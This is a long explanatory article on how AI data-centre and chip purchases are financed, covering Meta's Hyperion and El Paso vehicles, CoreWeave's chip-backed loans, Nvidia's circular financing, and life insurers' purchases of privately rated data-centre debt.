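Both judgements can be correct. If there is a 65% chance that Meta renews, and a 50% chance that the campus sells for too little if it doesn't, the chance of a guarantee payment at the first renewal date is only 17.5%. Neither renewal nor a guarantee payment is likely enough to meet its accounting test, so Meta records neither liability. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum" and argues that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. That is slightly overstated, because Meta would owe neither if it left and the campus sold for a high price, but this is the only exception.

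The third rule determines whether Beignet's debt counts as Meta's own. A company has to include another entity in its accounts if it controls the activities that most affect that entity's results and has a large enough stake in those results. Meta is the campus's builder, manager and only tenant, which looks a lot like control. Meta argues that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants and selling the buildings, and that it doesn't control those.

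Its auditor, EY, accepted the argument but called the judgement "especially challenging" and listed it as a critical audit matter, a formal warning to investors that an audit involved a difficult judgement. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine for bankers, concludes that other companies can't count on getting the same accounting treatment by copying the deal, because another auditor might decide differently.

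Meta discloses in a note to its accounts that it could lose up to $46 billion on the venture, counting its stake, its promised funding, the first leases and the full guarantee. But an investor who looks only at Meta's reported debt will not see this exposure.

### The $970 billion of leases

Hyperion is a small part of the hyperscalers' total lease commitments. The rating agency Moody's calculated in February 2026 that the five hyperscalers had about $970 billion of these commitments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. The commitments had doubled in a year, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

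The $970 billion is rent due over many years, much of it for ordinary leases on buildings that aren't finished yet, so it shouldn't be read as hidden debt. At the end of March 2026, Meta alone had $183 billion of leases that had not yet started, with terms of up to 30 years. But a company can't cancel these leases just because demand is weak, so in a slump they would restrict it much as debt would.

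Rating agencies disagree about how to treat the guarantees. Moody's says the accounting doesn't match the economics of the Hyperion deal, and that it may add such promises to a company's debt when it sets a rating. S&P, which Beignet hired to assess the deal, adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an independent appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed sum, so Meta could leave without paying. This is reasonable as long as the appraisal holds, but the appraiser valued the campus during a shortage of data centres, and if Meta left, it would probably do so after the shortage had ended.

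Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The term refers to obligations that work like debt but mostly sit outside the company's balance sheet. A hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake in a vehicle, signs a long lease and perhaps gives a guarantee. This replaces a large upfront payment with many years of rent, and the vehicle's lenders rely on the hyperscaler to repay them.

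The BIS economists are concerned about the financial links these vehicles create. Private credit funds and insurers hold the vehicles' debt, and banks provide the vehicles with credit lines. Trouble could start if a vehicle can't refinance its loans, if private lenders pull back in a downturn, or if hyperscalers have to honour their guarantees.

Other BIS research is less alarming. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in January that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but warned that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high expectations for their earnings. Hyperscalers have borrowed far more since then.

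### Was it worth the extra interest?

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. Van Nieuwerburgh's paper estimates that Beignet's interest rate was at least 1 percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds, or more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. His slides give figures of 1.2 points and $5.7 billion. Meta bears this cost through its rent, which has to cover the interest.

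In return, Meta keeps its reported debt low and protects its credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the main benefit is to the share price. Investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a software company than at one that owns infrastructure, so Meta has a reason to look like a software company. Its shares were worth $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so a rise of about 0.35% would cover the $5.7 billion cost.

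No one has measured whether it did. Investors who read the notes to Meta's accounts have no reason to pay extra for the shares. Meta did gain the right to leave a $27 billion campus after four years of use, provided it covers any shortfall.

The lenders earned at least a percentage point more each year than Meta's ordinary bondholders, for slightly more risk. S&P's analysts thought the project was fairly risky on its own, according to The Information, but they rated its bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating, because of Meta's support.

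The bonds' first buyers may even have been overpaid, since the price rose from 100 to 110 after the sale, which cut the yield for new buyers to 5.68% and earned Pimco a profit of about $2 billion. Part of the higher interest rate probably compensates buyers for the bonds being harder to sell, since the main bond indices leave them out and Beignet doesn't have to file yearly reports with the US securities regulator.

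More broadly, supporters of such deals argue, in a case Van Nieuwerburgh also sets out, that a company with a strong credit rating signs a long lease before the developer builds the campus. If that tenant leaves, they say, plenty of others want the capacity. They add that the lenders include pension funds and bond funds that have not borrowed to invest, so these funds can take losses without failing.

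The tenant's strength is a good reason, and the main one, to expect Hyperion's lenders to be repaid. The argument about replacement tenants is weaker because it assumes that today's shortage will still exist when a tenant wants to leave. The argument about unborrowed money doesn't apply to life insurers, which owe policyholders most of what they invest.

### El Paso, and a weaker tenant

Meta used a similar structure in July 2026 for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. (The vehicle is called Sopaipilla. Like a beignet, a sopaipilla is a fried pastry.)

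| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Final repayment | 2049 | 2048 |
| Planned opening | 2029 | 2028 |

Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth $2.3 billion, BlackRock contributed $4.9 billion of cash, and Meta took $1 billion out. That left BlackRock with roughly its agreed 80% share. According to La República's *BlackRock prevé deuda de más de US$12.000 millones para centro de datos* (2026), the borrower is the company that holds BlackRock's stake, not the venture itself. The bondholders therefore depend on the rent that the venture passes on to that company.

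Investors were less enthusiastic this time. 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！* (2026) reports that they ordered about $20 billion of the bonds, or 1.6 times the amount on sale. Meta's own $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 had attracted orders for more than four times the amount on sale. Sellers of highly rated bonds can usually cut the interest rate as orders come in, but BlackRock had to pay about what it first offered, 2.875 percentage points more than US government bonds of similar length. The Hyperion bonds were trading at a smaller premium. Even so, the sale was slightly larger than planned and the price rose when trading began, so lenders were still willing to lend, but at a higher interest rate.

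In the same month, Meta announced that Hyperion would grow to 5 gigawatts, at a cost of $50 billion. It will own the extra capacity itself rather than through such a vehicle, according to 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026).

A weaker tenant exposes lenders to a different risk, that their debt will be downgraded to "junk", meaning below investment grade. Schmedders reports that Pimco's funds put $10 billion into the debt of a data centre for Oracle in April 2026. S&P rated Oracle BBB in February, two steps above junk. If S&P rated an Oracle project one step below its tenant, as it did with Hyperion, the debt would get BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, and a single downgrade would make it junk.

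Oracle also has less money to fall back on, because it is spending far more than its business brings in. It is counting on large payments from OpenAI, whose growth has stalled, so someone who lends against an Oracle data centre may also be relying on OpenAI. Oracle's promise to pay rent is worth less than Meta's, even for an identical building.

### From construction loan to bond

Hyperion is unusual because one set of bonds pays for construction and lasts as long as the leases, whereas most projects borrow at least twice. *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (Callahan, 2026) describes how different lenders finance a data centre at different stages of its life.

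A bank usually lends first, for a few years, while the data centre is being built and earns nothing. Once the tenant is paying rent, the owner sells longer-term debt to investors and uses the money to repay the bank, which can then lend to another project. The new debt may be an ordinary bond or a securitisation. Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) are backed by mortgages on the buildings, while asset-backed securities (ABS) are usually backed by the rent and other income from a group of data centres.

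The owner risks being unable to raise enough from bonds to repay the bank when the construction loan falls due. Suppose a building earns $150 million a year after costs, and bond investors require a debt service coverage ratio of 1.25, which limits debt payments to $120 million a year. At 6% interest over 20 years, those payments support $1.38 billion of debt, enough to repay a construction loan of $1.35 billion. At 8%, they support only $1.18 billion, so the owner has to find another $170 million, even though the building is full and the tenant is paying on time.

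Long bonds like Hyperion's remove this risk. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) concludes that they have pushed back the "maturity wall", the period when many loans come due at once. But they don't help the many developers who still borrow from a bank first. S&P Global (2026) estimates that lenders committed $122 billion of credit to US data-centre properties in 2025. The average loan was $1.2 billion and the median was $40 million, so a few very large loans make up most of the total.

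### Do banks lend carelessly when they plan to sell?

A bank that sells a loan after a few months collects its fee and passes the risk of default to the buyer, so it has less reason to check the borrower carefully than a bank that keeps the loan for 20 years. Economists call this the originate-to-distribute problem. It could be serious for data centres, because outside investors find it hard to judge a building's power supply, cooling and contracts.

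Gete and Mercader (2026), in *Datacenter Mortgages and the Originate-to-Distribute Model*, looked for signs that banks make data centre loans in order to sell them, using 550 American data centres with mortgages. They scored each bank by its balance sheet, giving high scores to banks that hold few loans but do a lot of trading and short-term borrowing against securities, because such banks tend to sell the loans they make. High-scoring banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, made about $95 billion of the loans.

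After adjusting for size, state, year and several other factors, the high-scoring banks' loans were about 3.4 times as large per square foot as other lenders' loans, and 3.6 times as large relative to rent. These banks were also more likely to lend to companies that do nothing except own data centres. When Gete and Mercader compare only similar properties financed by banks, the high-scoring banks still lend about twice as much. The gap remains when they leave out the 16 largest banks, so bank size alone can't explain it.

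The big trading banks may have more debt per square foot because they finance most of the AI campuses, even if they check every borrower carefully. An AI data centre has much more power and cooling per square foot than an older one, so each square foot costs more to build and needs a bigger loan. Gete and Mercader don't fully rule out this explanation because they don't adjust for megawatts.

Their property values look unreliable too. In the most extreme case, the loan is 369 times the building's estimated value, far more than any bank would knowingly lend. The estimates come from tax records, land prices and basic rent for the building's shell, so they probably leave out much of the expensive equipment that the loan paid for. Gete and Mercader calculate that hidden differences between the properties could explain away the result only if those differences mattered more than four times as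 much as everything the study adjusted for. This is somewhat reassuring, but differences in power density could plausibly matter that much.

The best test would be whether these banks' loans default more often. Gete and Mercader couldn't run it because they had no repayment data and data-centre lending has never been through a wave of defaults. Earlier research on offices, shops and other commercial property found that borrowers fell behind more often on loans that lenders had made in order to sell.

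## What stands behind loans to smaller AI cloud companies?

If AI disappoints, Meta can still pay Hyperion's rent from its advertising business, but CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, has no such business. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, the company lost $1.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $5.1 billion. Despite that loss, lenders have since let it more than double its debt, to about $47.5 billion at the end of September 2026. Much of the borrowed money buys chips, which lose value much faster than buildings.

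### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave mainly finances its chips with delayed draw term loans, in which lenders commit a maximum sum and pay it out in stages. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compares the terms of seven of them. Together with the annual report, it shows how they work:

1. A customer signs a contract for a fixed amount of computing over several years. The contract is "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the money even if it leaves the chips idle. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's contracts lasted about five years on average.
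2. CoreWeave puts the contract into a special purpose vehicle, which buys the chips.
3. Lenders advance money as the vehicle buys equipment. Under the newest loan they cover up to 70% of the spending at each stage, and CoreWeave has to find the rest.
4. The customer's payments go into the vehicle's own account. Lenders take their interest and principal first, and CoreWeave gets what is left.
5. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips. On most of the loans they can also demand repayment from CoreWeave itself.

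The customer's promise is weaker than Meta's at Hyperion, where Meta manages the construction and pays for any delays. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, points out that CoreWeave's customers must pay only if the company delivers the computing. CoreWeave rents most of its data centres, and in November 2025 it announced that one provider was late with several of them. A lender could therefore have trouble with a loan even if the customer is as creditworthy as Microsoft.

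### Same chips, different customers

CoreWeave first borrowed this way in 2023, at an effective interest rate of about 15%. In the best-known early deal, in May 2024, the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led a $7.5 billion loan facility (the limit is $7.6 billion in CoreWeave's filing). Schmedders lists Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ among the other lenders.

The loan terms depended on who the customer was. The lenders covered 90% of the equipment's cost on the facility's investment-grade loans. On the others, they covered 60% and charged up to 13 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for most American business loans. A later part of the same facility reportedly covers 90% of the cost if Microsoft has promised to pay for the equipment, and 75% if OpenAI has.

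Two loans from 2026 show how far apart the terms can be.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan | $8.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Ratings | A3 and A (low) | Ba2 and BB+ |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.25 points | 5.5 points |
| Customers | reportedly Meta | a mix of AI, finance and technology companies |
| CoreWeave guarantees it | no | yes |

According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), the March loan was the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating. The August loan is rated junk, and once CoreWeave has drawn all of it, the extra 3.25 percentage points of interest will cost about $85 million a year. CoreWeave guarantees the August loan but not the safer March loan, which suggests that its promise to repay adds little compared with a strong customer's contract.

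### What if the customer leaves in year three?

Suppose a vehicle buys $1.25 billion of chips with a $1 billion loan, and the chips lose 30% of their value each year. Under a fast schedule, the vehicle repays $250 million a year for four years. Under a slow one, it repays $100 million a year and owes the rest at the end of year five. The table ignores interest.

| End of year | Value of chips | Owed, fast schedule | Owed, slow schedule |
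|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $875 million | $750 million | $900 million |
| 2 | $613 million | $500 million | $800 million |
| 3 | $429 million | $250 million | $700 million |

If the customer goes bankrupt at the end of year three and the lenders sell the chips, they are fully repaid under the fast schedule, with $179 million left over. Under the slow schedule, they lose $271 million, or 39% of what the vehicle still owes them.

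The result depends on how quickly the chips lose value, and nobody knows how long they will stay useful. If they lose 15% of their value a year, they are worth $768 million after three years, enough to cover even the slow loan. If they lose 45% a year, they are worth $208 million, which is $42 million too little to cover even the fast loan. As at Hyperion, lenders could lose their tenant and much of their collateral's value at once in an AI slump, and other lenders might be selling the same kind of chips in the same month.

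The 2024 facility has a fairly fast repayment schedule. CoreWeave must repay enough to keep the cash still due from customers at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments, or to keep the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, whichever requires the larger payment. The debt on the original part of the facility fell from $5.0 billion to $2.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The August loan is riskier. It runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it last about three years on average, which is the 24-month gap that Schmedders warns about. CoreWeave confirms both figures in its announcement and contrasts the loan with earlier ones, whose contracts lasted as long as the debt. If CoreWeave repays the full $2.6 billion evenly over five years, it will still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ends, and it will need customers to rent three-year-old chips for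 another two years.

CoreWeave replies that short contracts often command higher prices, and that it can renew them or rent the chips to other customers. That would work well in a shortage like today's. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, as Fortune (2026) reports. But outsiders can't check how much of the debt depends on renewals, because CoreWeave omits the repayment percentages for its four newest loans from its public filings.

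### The debt outside the vehicles

Only $17.6 billion of CoreWeave's debt is in these vehicles. CoreWeave owes another $6.9 billion in vendor finance (credit from equipment and software suppliers), which it has to repay even if a project fails. Most of the remaining $23 billion is unsecured notes, whose holders have no chips or contracts as collateral. They rely on whatever cash reaches CoreWeave after each vehicle has paid its lenders.

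CoreWeave made a net loss of $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, and its net interest cost was $846 million, or 23% of its $3.66 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its adjusted operating income was $379 million (Equibles, 2026), less than half of the interest cost.

That measure of income deducts depreciation on chips CoreWeave has already bought, so the company can still pay its interest. Before depreciation, it earned $1.5 billion in the second quarter, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). Its interest cost that quarter was $640 million. Repaying principal will be harder. CoreWeave has $11 billion due in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it expected three months earlier. Its 2026 revenue should be $13.0–13.3 billion.

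Cape Fear Advisors estimates that $4.7–6.8 billion of the principal due in 2027 (43–62%) is outside the vehicles. CoreWeave also needs money for new equipment, since it plans to spend $37–39 billion on capital projects in 2026. In the first nine months of the year it borrowed $14.5 billion through unsecured notes, more than half of its new debt. It now says it won't sell more of these notes through 2027 unless yields fall. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

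CoreWeave expects to fund itself through loans to new financing vehicles, vendor finance, its own cash flow and customers' prepayments. It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. These let CoreWeave borrow less now, but a customer that has paid in advance will pay less later, so the same contract supports less debt. Under some of the loan agreements, a contract's value explicitly excludes money already received.

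CoreWeave depends less on one customer than it used to. Microsoft supplied about 67% of its revenue in 2025, while the largest customer's share in the third quarter of 2026 was 30%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Its immediate problem is that it has to pay for chips before most of the money from its $132.5 billion backlog arrives. If lenders hesitated for a year, the holders of its unsecured notes would probably suffer well before the lenders to its vehicles did.

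### Borrowing someone else's credit rating

Many AI companies are too young or too unprofitable for lenders to trust their promise to pay rent for 15 years. A richer company can solve this by promising to pay the rent if the AI company doesn't.

Suppose a data centre's owner has borrowed $1 billion, and there is a 20% chance that its tenant fails. If that happens, the lenders lose half their money. Their expected loss is $100 million (20% × $500 million). Now suppose a large technology company guarantees the whole debt, and there is only a 2% chance that it can't pay when the tenant fails. The lenders' expected loss falls to $2 million, so a rating agency can give the debt a rating much closer to the guarantor's than to the tenant's. But the guarantor now has an expected loss of $98 million, so the total expected loss is still $100 million.

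The guarantee can reduce the total loss if the guarantor can make better use of the building than the lenders could. Google, which partly backs the debt on Fluidstack's data centres for Anthropic, runs a large cloud business and might want the space, whereas a bond fund would have to look for a tenant. Since Google covers only part of the loss, lenders still bear some of the risk. This may help explain why they wanted a higher interest rate at Lake Mariner than on the chip debt that Broadcom backs.

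A rating that depends on another company's credit can also fall for reasons unrelated to the project. Schmedders reports that S&P changed its outlook to negative for the financing vehicles behind the Hyperion and El Paso campuses when it did the same for Meta, even though neither campus had lost its tenant.

CoreWeave's main outside support comes from Nvidia, which has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. The August loan's final repayment is due before then, so Nvidia could fill the 24-month gap as a customer. CoreWeave valued the agreement at $6.3 billion in a Business Wire release.

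Nvidia could easily afford $6.3 billion, which is less than a tenth of its quarterly revenue. But the sum is only about 13% of CoreWeave's debt. If that is close to the most Nvidia would pay, the promise would help CoreWeave through the loss of a medium-sized customer but not through a general slump. Nvidia's promise to buy computing is also less useful to a lender than a promise to repay the loan would be. And Nvidia would have to pay just when weak demand for computing was hurting its own chip sales.

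### When Nvidia pays for Nvidia's chips

In circular financing, a supplier provides the money that its customer uses to buy from it. Nvidia and CoreWeave are a good example, because Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in 2026 and all of CoreWeave's GPUs are Nvidia's. The money could flow like this:

1. Nvidia pays CoreWeave $2 billion for new shares.
2. CoreWeave uses the $2 billion as its 30% share of an equipment purchase, and lenders add the other 70%, or $4.7 billion.
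3. A vehicle spends the $6.7 billion on servers and networking. Much of it goes to Nvidia, directly or through the companies that build the servers.
4. Nvidia reports its part as revenue.
5. Customers rent the computing, and the vehicle uses their payments to repay the lenders.

Nobody outside CoreWeave can tell which dollars bought which chips, but with a 70% loan, Nvidia's $2 billion could account for at most about 18% of CoreWeave's planned capital spending for the year. Nvidia's money therefore can't account for most of CoreWeave's purchases.

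Whether the arrangement misleads investors about demand depends on whether the customers in the last step pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. If they do, Nvidia has helped a growing buyer order sooner. If they don't, Nvidia has reported revenue that it partly funded itself, with lenders funding most of the rest. Nvidia's accounts show the sale the same way in both cases, at least until CoreWeave gets into trouble.

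So far, most of the demand seems real. Microsoft supplied two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and has a large, profitable business of its own. Intrator said in August that prices for CoreWeave's newest chips were "setting new highs", which would be surprising if Nvidia's money were the main source of demand for them.

Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity could make a fall in demand harder to spot. If other customers left and Nvidia rented the idle chips, CoreWeave would still report full data centres and steady revenue. Investors would need to know who was paying, but CoreWeave's quarterly report doesn't name its largest customer.

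Ordinary vendor finance is less worrying. Manufacturers have long lent customers the money to buy machinery. CoreWeave owed equipment makers $3.8 billion at the end of 2025, mostly for one to three years, with the equipment as collateral. Such a loan doesn't exaggerate demand if the buyer records it as debt and has outside customers whose payments can cover it. But the manufacturer can still lose heavily if the buyer fails to attract those customers, as telecoms equipment makers did after 2000.

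A smaller deal shows how hard it can be to tell a customer's advance payment from a loan. In August 2024, a Magnetar venture gave CoreWeave a refundable deposit of $230 million for computing that companies in its portfolio might use. Six months later, the two sides agreed that either could end the arrangement, and CoreWeave reclassified the deposit as a loan.

In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield, some of which also invest money for life insurers. That is 250 times what Nvidia put into CoreWeave's shares this year. The plan will test whether outside investors believe in the demand if they supply the money and take the losses, but if Nvidia promises to cover the losses, their willingness to lend will mostly show that they trust Nvidia.

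## Why do life insurers buy data-centre debt?

Apollo, one of the firms in Nvidia's $500 billion plan, owns Athene, which sells annuities. Annuities are a useful source of money for a lender because customers usually face a charge for withdrawing their savings early. Americans bought a record $461 billion of retail annuities in 2025 (Rosanes, *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*), and insurers had to invest that money.

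### Promise 5%, earn 6.5%

An insurer that promises its customers 5% and earns 6.5% on their savings has a spread of 1.5 percentage points. It pays its commissions, staff and other costs out of the spread and keeps the rest.

The insurer in the first section had $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of liabilities and a surplus of $8 billion. Suppose its costs are $0.9 billion a year. At a 6.5% yield, it earns $6.5 billion, credits its customers $4.6 billion (5% of $92 billion) and has $1 billion left before tax. The table shows what happens at other yields.

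| Yield on investments | Profit | Return on surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | nothing | 0% |
| 6.5% | $1 billion | 12.5% |
| 7.5% | $2 billion | 25% |

An extra percentage point of yield on $100 billion doubles the insurer's profit, because it owes customers none of the extra income. Losses also fall on the insurer, so if $2 billion of the investments became worthless, it would lose only 2% of its assets but a quarter of its surplus.

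Real insurers have similar proportions. American life insurers had a surplus of $540.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to the *U.S. Life and A&H Insurance Industry Analysis Report* (2026) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. Their investments total $6.1 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), or about $11 for each dollar of surplus. An extra percentage point of return across the whole portfolio would therefore add about 11 points to the yearly return on surplus.

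Hyperion's bonds paid 6.58%, while life insurers' average yield in 2025 was only 4.5%, partly because they still own many bonds from years when interest rates were lower. Insurers compete for savers, and one that earns a higher yield can offer a better rate than its rivals and still make a profit. When interest rates fell in 2025, insurers earned less on new investments, but the rates they had to offer customers fell more slowly.

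### Do 20-year leases suit annuities?

An insurer that promises 5% for 20 years takes a risk if it buys a five-year bond. If interest rates have fallen by the time the bond matures, the insurer may have to reinvest at 4% and lose a percentage point a year for the next 15 years. A 20-year bond removes most of that risk. The life insurers' trade association, ACLI (2026), calls this "maturity matching", and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* (2026) argues that insurers need a steady supply of long-term assets to do it. Debt backed by a data centre with a long lease to Microsoft or Meta can be one such asset.

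Insurers also say they are well placed to own debt that is hard to sell. A bond fund needs bonds it can sell quickly because it may have to repay its investors at short notice. An insurer that plans to hold a bond until it matures can accept one that is harder to sell in return for more interest. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, estimates that selling an entire issue of privately rated bonds would raise its yield by about half a percentage point more than selling a comparable publicly rated issue. On a ten-year bond, that extra rise would cut the price by nearly 4%, but only an owner that has to sell would bear the loss.

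Life insurers held $807 billion of private, hard-to-sell bonds at the end of 2025, up $122 billion in a year, according to Moody's figures that Rosanes reports. Only part of this money finances data centres.

Long-term data-centre debt is a good match for pensions and lifetime incomes, whose payments the insurer can forecast from life expectancy. It is a weaker match for annuities that guarantee a rate for five years, because customers can then take their money elsewhere, while Hyperion's last repayment isn't due until 2049. Customers can also surrender many annuities before the guarantee ends, although a surrender charge discourages them. Policyholders move their money even in calm years. Life insurers paid out $487.6 billion in surrenders in 2025, equal to about 61% of premiums, according to NAIC's *Macroprudential Risk Dashboard* (2026), though most of this was ordinary business.

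Long-dated debt suits some insurers' obligations better than others'. McKinsey's *Beyond $1 trillion* finds that large insurers' obligations have lengthened, while those of smaller firms have stayed the same length or become shorter. Large insurers backed by private investment firms put about 25% of their assets into long-dated investments, compared with 8–14% across the wider industry. Whether an insurer can safely hold a 20-year data-centre bond depends on which obligations the bond is meant to cover.

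### How much capital does $100 million of debt need?

Insurers can't simply buy the debt with the highest yield, because riskier investments require more capital. Under the US risk-based capital rules, the NAIC assigns each credit rating a factor, and the insurer multiplies the value of the bond by that factor. NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026) gives 0.816% for bonds rated A, 1.523% for BBB and 4.537% for BB. The factors for $100 million of debt therefore produce these amounts:

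- A-rated debt needs $816,000.
- BBB-rated debt needs $1,523,000.
- BB-rated debt, which is junk, needs $4,537,000.

The factors come from a simulation of 400 bonds over ten years. In each of 2,000 trials, the model generates a series of good and bad economic years, and each bond's chance of default depends on its rating and the economy. The NAIC chose factors that provide enough capital in at least 92% of the trials for each rating category, and in 96% for the whole portfolio.

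At the end of 2025, the life insurance industry held about 4.4 times the minimum capital set by the formula. Its capital was 886% of the "authorised control level", which is half the formula amount and the point at which a regulator may take control of an insurer.

Suppose an insurer lends $100 million and earns $2 million a year from the loan after paying policyholders and other costs. The next table applies the 4.4 multiple and ignores defaults, tax and the formula's adjustments for diversification.

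| Rating | Capital the insurer holds | Yearly return on that capital |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3.6 million | 56% |
| BBB | $6.7 million | 30% |
| BB | $20.0 million | 10% |

The borrower and the interest rate are the same in every row, but the return is three times as high with a BBB rating as with a BB rating. To earn 30% on the BB loan, the insurer would need a $6 million profit, so the borrower would have to pay 4 percentage points more interest.

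CoreWeave's two loans from 2026 show that the market may not pay that much more. Moody's rated the March loan A3 (equivalent to A−) and the August loan Ba2 (equivalent to BB). The August loan pays 3.25 percentage points more. If an insurer earned $2 million on $100 million of the March loan, its return on capital would be about 45%. It would earn $5.25 million on the same amount of the August loan, but its return would be only 26% because it would have to hold much more capital.

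Developers therefore have a strong reason to get an investment-grade rating for their debt before offering it to insurers. A guarantee from Meta or Google can make a deal attractive to an insurer even at a lower interest rate. Lucas reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that many projects get such ratings while the buildings are still under construction. The NAIC's ongoing review of those ratings includes the tenants' credit, the conditions under which they can end their leases, and the builders' records of delays and cost overruns.

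The capital rules have affected insurers' purchases before. Until 2021, the NAIC used six categories, so a bond rated AAA and one rated A− both had a factor of 0.39%. Insurers had a reason to buy the A− bond, which paid more interest. The NAIC then introduced 20 categories, with factors of 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−. This removed most of that incentive but also made a slightly better rating more valuable.

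### Are private ratings too generous?

A private letter rating is a credit rating shown only to the investors in a deal and to their regulator. Some borrowers prefer one because they don't want to publish their accounts, and there is little point in publishing a rating for a bond that only a few investors own. The NAIC's capital formula treats private and public ratings the same.

US life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bonds, according to a Columbia Business School study described in Institutional Investor. Ratings on insurers' data-centre projects are also mostly private. Small and mid-sized agencies such as KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market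 Grows* (2025).

The most direct test of private ratings is to compare them with the regulator's own assessments of the same bonds. NAIC staff examined 109 securities that switched in 2023 from an in-house NAIC assessment to a private rating. About 97% received a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average improvement was 2.74 notches (one notch is a single step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB+). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* adds that the average was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, and that 17 of the securities moved from junk to investment grade.

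The NAIC later withdrew the study, saying that people could misconstrue the information. The securities that switched are probably ones that the agencies rated unusually generously, because an insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating that will be worse than the NAIC's. The study therefore doesn't measure the average gap for all privately rated debt.

Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* by comparing similar bonds from the same company in the same quarter. They found that a privately rated bond had a capital factor about 1.9 percentage points lower than a publicly rated one. Yet privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds in the same rating category. Insurers that faced larger increases in required capital under the 2021 reform bought more privately rated bonds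 afterwards, especially if they had little capital to spare.

That pattern is hard to explain if insurers use private ratings only to keep borrowers' information confidential. But the extra interest doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, because ratings measure the risk of default, while investors also want compensation for holding debt they can't easily sell.

Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more than comparable public bonds when insurers bought them, and that a substantial part of the extra yield compensated insurers for the bonds being hard to sell. From 2020 to 2025, the default rate on privately rated bonds was also about 0.5 percentage points higher than on public bonds with the same rating, equivalent to a rating one notch lower. Among investment-grade bonds alone, the gap was 1.3 points, or three notches.

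If the estimate applied to a $100 million data-centre loan rated BBB, the loan would merit a BB rating, three notches lower, and the capital formula would require the insurer to hold $4.5 million instead of $1.5 million. But the estimate is an average for many kinds of debt, and few of the data centres in this boom have been open long enough to show whether their debt is rated accurately.

### The rating agencies' reply

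KBRA says that it uses the same methods, rating scales and committees for public and private ratings, and that the only difference is who receives the result. KBRA also points out in a research summary that a higher capital requirement is not a loss. If the NAIC lowers a bond's rating, the insurer has to hold more capital, but the borrower may still repay in full.

In the Columbia study, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi found that insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more often than public bonds with the same rating, although agencies downgraded the private ones less often. They estimated that the private ratings were two to three notches too high and that insurers therefore needed roughly $4–4.5 billion more capital. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, responded to the study in detail.

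The KBRA analysts raise several objections:

- A write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and the study counts a tiny write-down the same as a huge one.
- The strongest evidence concerns junk bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings, but the capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches.
- Even if the estimate is right, $4 billion is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. The industry's capital ratio would fall from 868% to 830% on 2024 figures.

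KBRA earns money from private ratings, so it has an interest in the answer, but the first and last objections are reasonable. The second has looked weaker since September, when Drexler and Polacek published their paper. They used defaults instead of write-downs and found a larger gap among investment-grade bonds than in the whole sample.

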